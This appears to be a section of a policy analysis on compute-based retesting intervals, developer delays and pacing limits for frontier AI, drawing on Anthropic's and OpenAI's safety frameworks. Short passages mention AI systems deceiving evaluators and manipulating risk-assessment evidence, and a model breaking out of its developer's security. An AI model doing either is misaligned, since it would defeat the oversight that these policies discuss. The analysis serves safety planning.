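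Effective compute grows faster than physical compute, so retesting based on it would be more frequent. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, compute and algorithms each improve 3× a year, so effective compute grows 9× a year. If two years of that progress happened in one year, effective compute would grow 81× that year.

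| Annual growth | What it describes | Time per twofold step | Time per fourfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | Slowest forecast of chip supply | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 2.5× | Recent chip sales | 9 months | 18 months |
| 5× | Training compute of the largest language models | 5 months | 10 months |
| 10× | Effective compute, at the low end of recent estimates | 4 months | 7 months |
| 81× | Effective compute at double the pace in Anthropic's example | 2 months | 4 months |

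METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace makes the 81× rate conceivable, although METR did not measure effective compute.

In the central projection, training compute grows 18× in three years, so developers who retest alignment methods after every fourfold increase would do so twice. With algorithms that improve 3× a year, effective compute grows almost 500×, and they would retest four times. If AI systems took over the research and added six orders of magnitude of effective compute in a year, as Greenblatt estimates, developers would have to retest every 37 days on average.

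### Compute triggers in company policy

Two companies adopted intervals of this kind in 2023. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Later that year, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled.

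Both companies were testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A developer can use such a test to decide to stop before a model becomes dangerous, but the test does not measure whether an alignment method still works on that model.

Anthropic combined its fourfold interval with a safety buffer. It designed its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still about 6× below the level that worried the company. A model that only just avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be 1.5× (6 ÷ 4) below that level. If effective compute grew 10× a year, evaluators would have about two months to finish their work before that margin ran out. Anthropic expected that more dangerous systems might need a larger buffer or a test at every doubling.

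In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six, because teams had been running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also dropped the 6× buffer, arguing that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy.

The version that took effect in July 2026 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed. The reports include alignment evaluations, which brings them closer to what the fifth premise requires.

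The policy's changelog explains the 2024 changes but gives no reason for dropping the fourfold trigger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list the company's reasons for the rewrite as a whole: a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful ones, strict thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached them, and it had come to see detailed requirements for future systems as too rigid. Only the concern about rigidity clearly applies to a compute trigger. The incentive problem applies less because a company has less room to argue about whether compute has quadrupled than about whether a model is dangerous.

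A later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that, until then, the company had been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. For stronger models, an internal committee recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects.

A calendar rule is stricter than a compute trigger when compute grows slowly. If effective compute grows less than 16× a year, it grows less than fourfold in six months, so a six-monthly report comes before a fourfold trigger would. At 81× a year, effective compute grows ninefold between reports. Anthropic's extra analyses could fill that gap, but they depend on the company judging a model to be significantly more capable or riskier. The 2023 policy set both a compute multiple and a time limit, so it would have prompted a test whether growth was fast or slow.

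### When one training run crosses several marks

The formula assumes smooth growth, but training compute jumps from one model to the next. A developer who went straight from the first superhuman system to a successor with 18 times its training compute would pass two fourfold increases, at 4× and 16×, in one training run. If the run lasted 100 days and used compute at a steady rate, it would reach those points on days 22 and 89. It would pass through Anthropic's 1.5× margin, from 4× to 6×, in eleven days.

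Better algorithms would make retests due sooner. If the same run reached almost 500 times the effective compute of the first system, it would pass 4× on day 1, 16× on day 3, 64× on day 13 and 256× on day 53. Evaluators would need three rounds of tests in the first two weeks. The developer could avoid this by first building systems of intermediate size, but that would take more time and compute.

Anthropic noted in 2023 that a model tested partway through training may seem less capable than it is, because it has not been through the later stages of training. It committed to fine-tuning such models before testing them. Alignment tests depend even more on those later stages, since much alignment training happens then.

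Repeating post-training at several points during the run added little compute when post-training took about a hundredth as much as pre-training. If reinforcement learning now takes as much compute as pre-training, repeating all of it at four points would triple the total. A shorter version would use less, but the developer would be testing a different procedure from the one that produces the final model.

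### Releases and the time that tests take

New models arrive more often than fourfold steps in effective compute. Anthropic completed its three unreleased models within about four months, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 about two months later. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If a company releases a model every two months and effective compute grows 10× a year, each release has about 1.5 times the effective compute of the last, and a fourfold step takes three or four releases.

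A company that tests every release therefore tests more often than a fourfold trigger requires, but has only about two months for each round. Thorough assessments can take longer. METR's inquiry at Anthropic, which covered the pace of research rather than the alignment of a particular model, took eleven weeks. Anthropic asks outside experts to comment on its Risk Reports within 30 days, and writing the reports takes additional time.

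If effective compute grows 10× a year, it grows 1.6× during an eleven-week assessment. At 81× a year, it grows 2.5×. At either rate, the findings would be slightly out of date when they appeared, but the tested system would still be within one fourfold step of the newest. Growth would have to reach about 700× a year for a fourfold step to take only eleven weeks. Greenblatt's estimate for fully automated research is far higher than that, and at his rate the tested system would be two fourfold steps behind the newest by the end of the assessment.

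### Whether AI systems could speed up the tests

AI systems that help to build successors could also help to test them. One sign of this is the automated alignment research that Anthropic reported in 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records another. In February 2026 the company set out to develop a method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic expected to finish in January 2027 but finished in October 2026 with an automated system, taking 229 days instead of 316. That is a useful saving, but Anthropic both set the target and judged whether it had met it.

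The time automation saves depends on the share of the work people must still do. Suppose an assessment takes eleven weeks and AI systems do part of it ten times as fast. If they can do four fifths of the work, the assessment takes about three weeks, short enough to keep up with a fourfold step every 37 days. If they can do only half, it takes about six weeks, which is too slow.

People may have to do more of the checking as AI systems improve. Anthropic warns in its policy that systems advanced enough to automate AI research might also do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and might be very good at deception. In that case, it recommends that evaluators consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

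Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but he too doubts it will help fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pre-training. He thinks a surge of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027. He sees unpublished results, but he made this forecast while arguing for limits on development.

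### Limits based on prediction error

Pachocki proposed those limits in November 2026. Developers would agree not to cross each one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's chain of thought. He also wants companies to agree on how to challenge one another's safety cases before they first use such models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

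He would base the limits partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had already suggested using loss to track effective compute. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, and a developer can measure it without knowing how much each contributed.

OpenAI's figures show why he chose it. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that it describes as transformative. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI may not yet be testing for them.

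Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. A trigger based on loss would therefore have prompted almost no retesting while OpenAI developed reasoning models. If McAleer is right that extensive reinforcement learning makes models harder to align, this trigger would have missed the change that mattered most for alignment.

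In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company by publishing its loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit, and he too notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (David Manheim, 2026) explains that figures from different companies are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic, for example, uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first model scores 0.90 per token and the second scores 0.72, which makes the second appear far more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number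 of characters instead would correct for this, but the companies would still need to use the same test text.

A developer could also cheat by training a model that appears weaker than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z, but it would predict ordinary text badly. They examine a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with lower loss for at least a few months, and think it would help less than other ways of slowing development, though it would still help.

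The proposal also lacks details needed to enforce it. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

### What a delay is worth

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The company said no safety incident prompted the decision.

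A delay of t years is worth a factor of g to the power t, the amount by which compute would otherwise have grown.

| Annual growth | 14 days | Six weeks | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 1.01× | 1.03× | 1.06× | 1.25× |
| 2.5× | 1.04× | 1.11× | 1.25× | 2.5× |
| 5× | 1.06× | 1.20× | 1.49× | 5× |
| 10× | 1.09× | 1.30× | 1.76× | 10× |
| 81× | 1.18× | 1.66× | 2.96× | 81× |

If compute grows 10× a year, it would grow by a factor of 1.3 over Anthropic's six weeks, well short of doubling. Over a year, it would grow by a factor of 10, which is between one and two fourfold steps. If supply limits had already slowed growth to 1.25× a year, another year would hardly affect the size of the next system, though researchers would still have the extra time.

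Anthropic seems to have used its six weeks mainly for security. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 employees moved to safety work. Better security makes it harder for people to steal a model or for a model to break out, but it does not show whether an alignment method will work on the next model.

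Dario Amodei also wants a waiting period before a new frontier model may help develop later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while he recommends 60 to 90 days. The longer wait would last about as long as METR's inquiry, so outsiders could complete a comparable assessment before the model began work on its successors.

The effect on research speed would depend on how much each generation relies on the last. Suppose a new model appears every 60 days and its developers cannot start on the next one without its help. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and slow progress by about a fifth. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 50% to 60%. In practice, the previous model could continue the research during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller.

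In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would combine speed limits on self-improvement, risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and controls on the overall pace of development. He still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

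### Competitors that carry on

A company that waits alone gains time to test its own systems, but it does not delay the frontier if its competitors continue and build the near successors instead.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", which makes sense given how short the leads are. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A year's delay by one company would therefore usually be longer than its lead.

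If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, its policy is to delay development as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If all competitors building such models have strong safety measures, it promises to match those measures, delaying development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

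Sceptics doubt this will happen. One told Scientific American that, China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". The magazine also reported that some researchers suspected a business motive because Anthropic had called for a pause only days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. The later delay is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because it held back a product after the shares had begun trading.

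Zvi, who supports slowing down, finds the argument about China weaker than Amodei does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that America's lead is larger than Amodei allows and that there are other ways to restrain China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it.

An agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Evaluators inside each company could do this, but Zvi reports that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Freedom Bunker quotes AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who thinks Amodei's plan depends too heavily on the regulator and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would shut out newcomers.

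### Hardware that accumulates

Even if everyone observed a pause, chips already on order would continue to arrive, and researchers could still improve algorithms with small experiments. In the central projection, the laboratory's effective compute grows about 7.9× a year. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate during a year-long pause, the first training run afterwards could increase effective compute by that full factor at once, with no intermediate systems to test.

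If developers then returned to the old trend, systems three years later would be as large as they would have been without the pause. Researchers would have gained a year to study existing systems, but no extra time with the larger ones.

A limit on each step would avoid the sudden jump. The formula for test intervals also works in reverse:

annual growth = k^(1 ÷ years per step)

Allowing one fourfold increase in effective compute every six months would permit growth of 16× a year, which is faster than the central projection, so it would slow nobody down. Allowing one a year would limit growth to 4×. After three years, developers who kept to that limit would have 64 times the effective compute of the first superhuman system, while their hardware and algorithms could support almost 500 times. Anyone who left the agreement could then build a system with nearly eight times the effective compute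 of those who stayed, so the temptation to leave would grow each year. Limiting chip production as well would reduce that temptation, but only after the data centres already under construction had opened.
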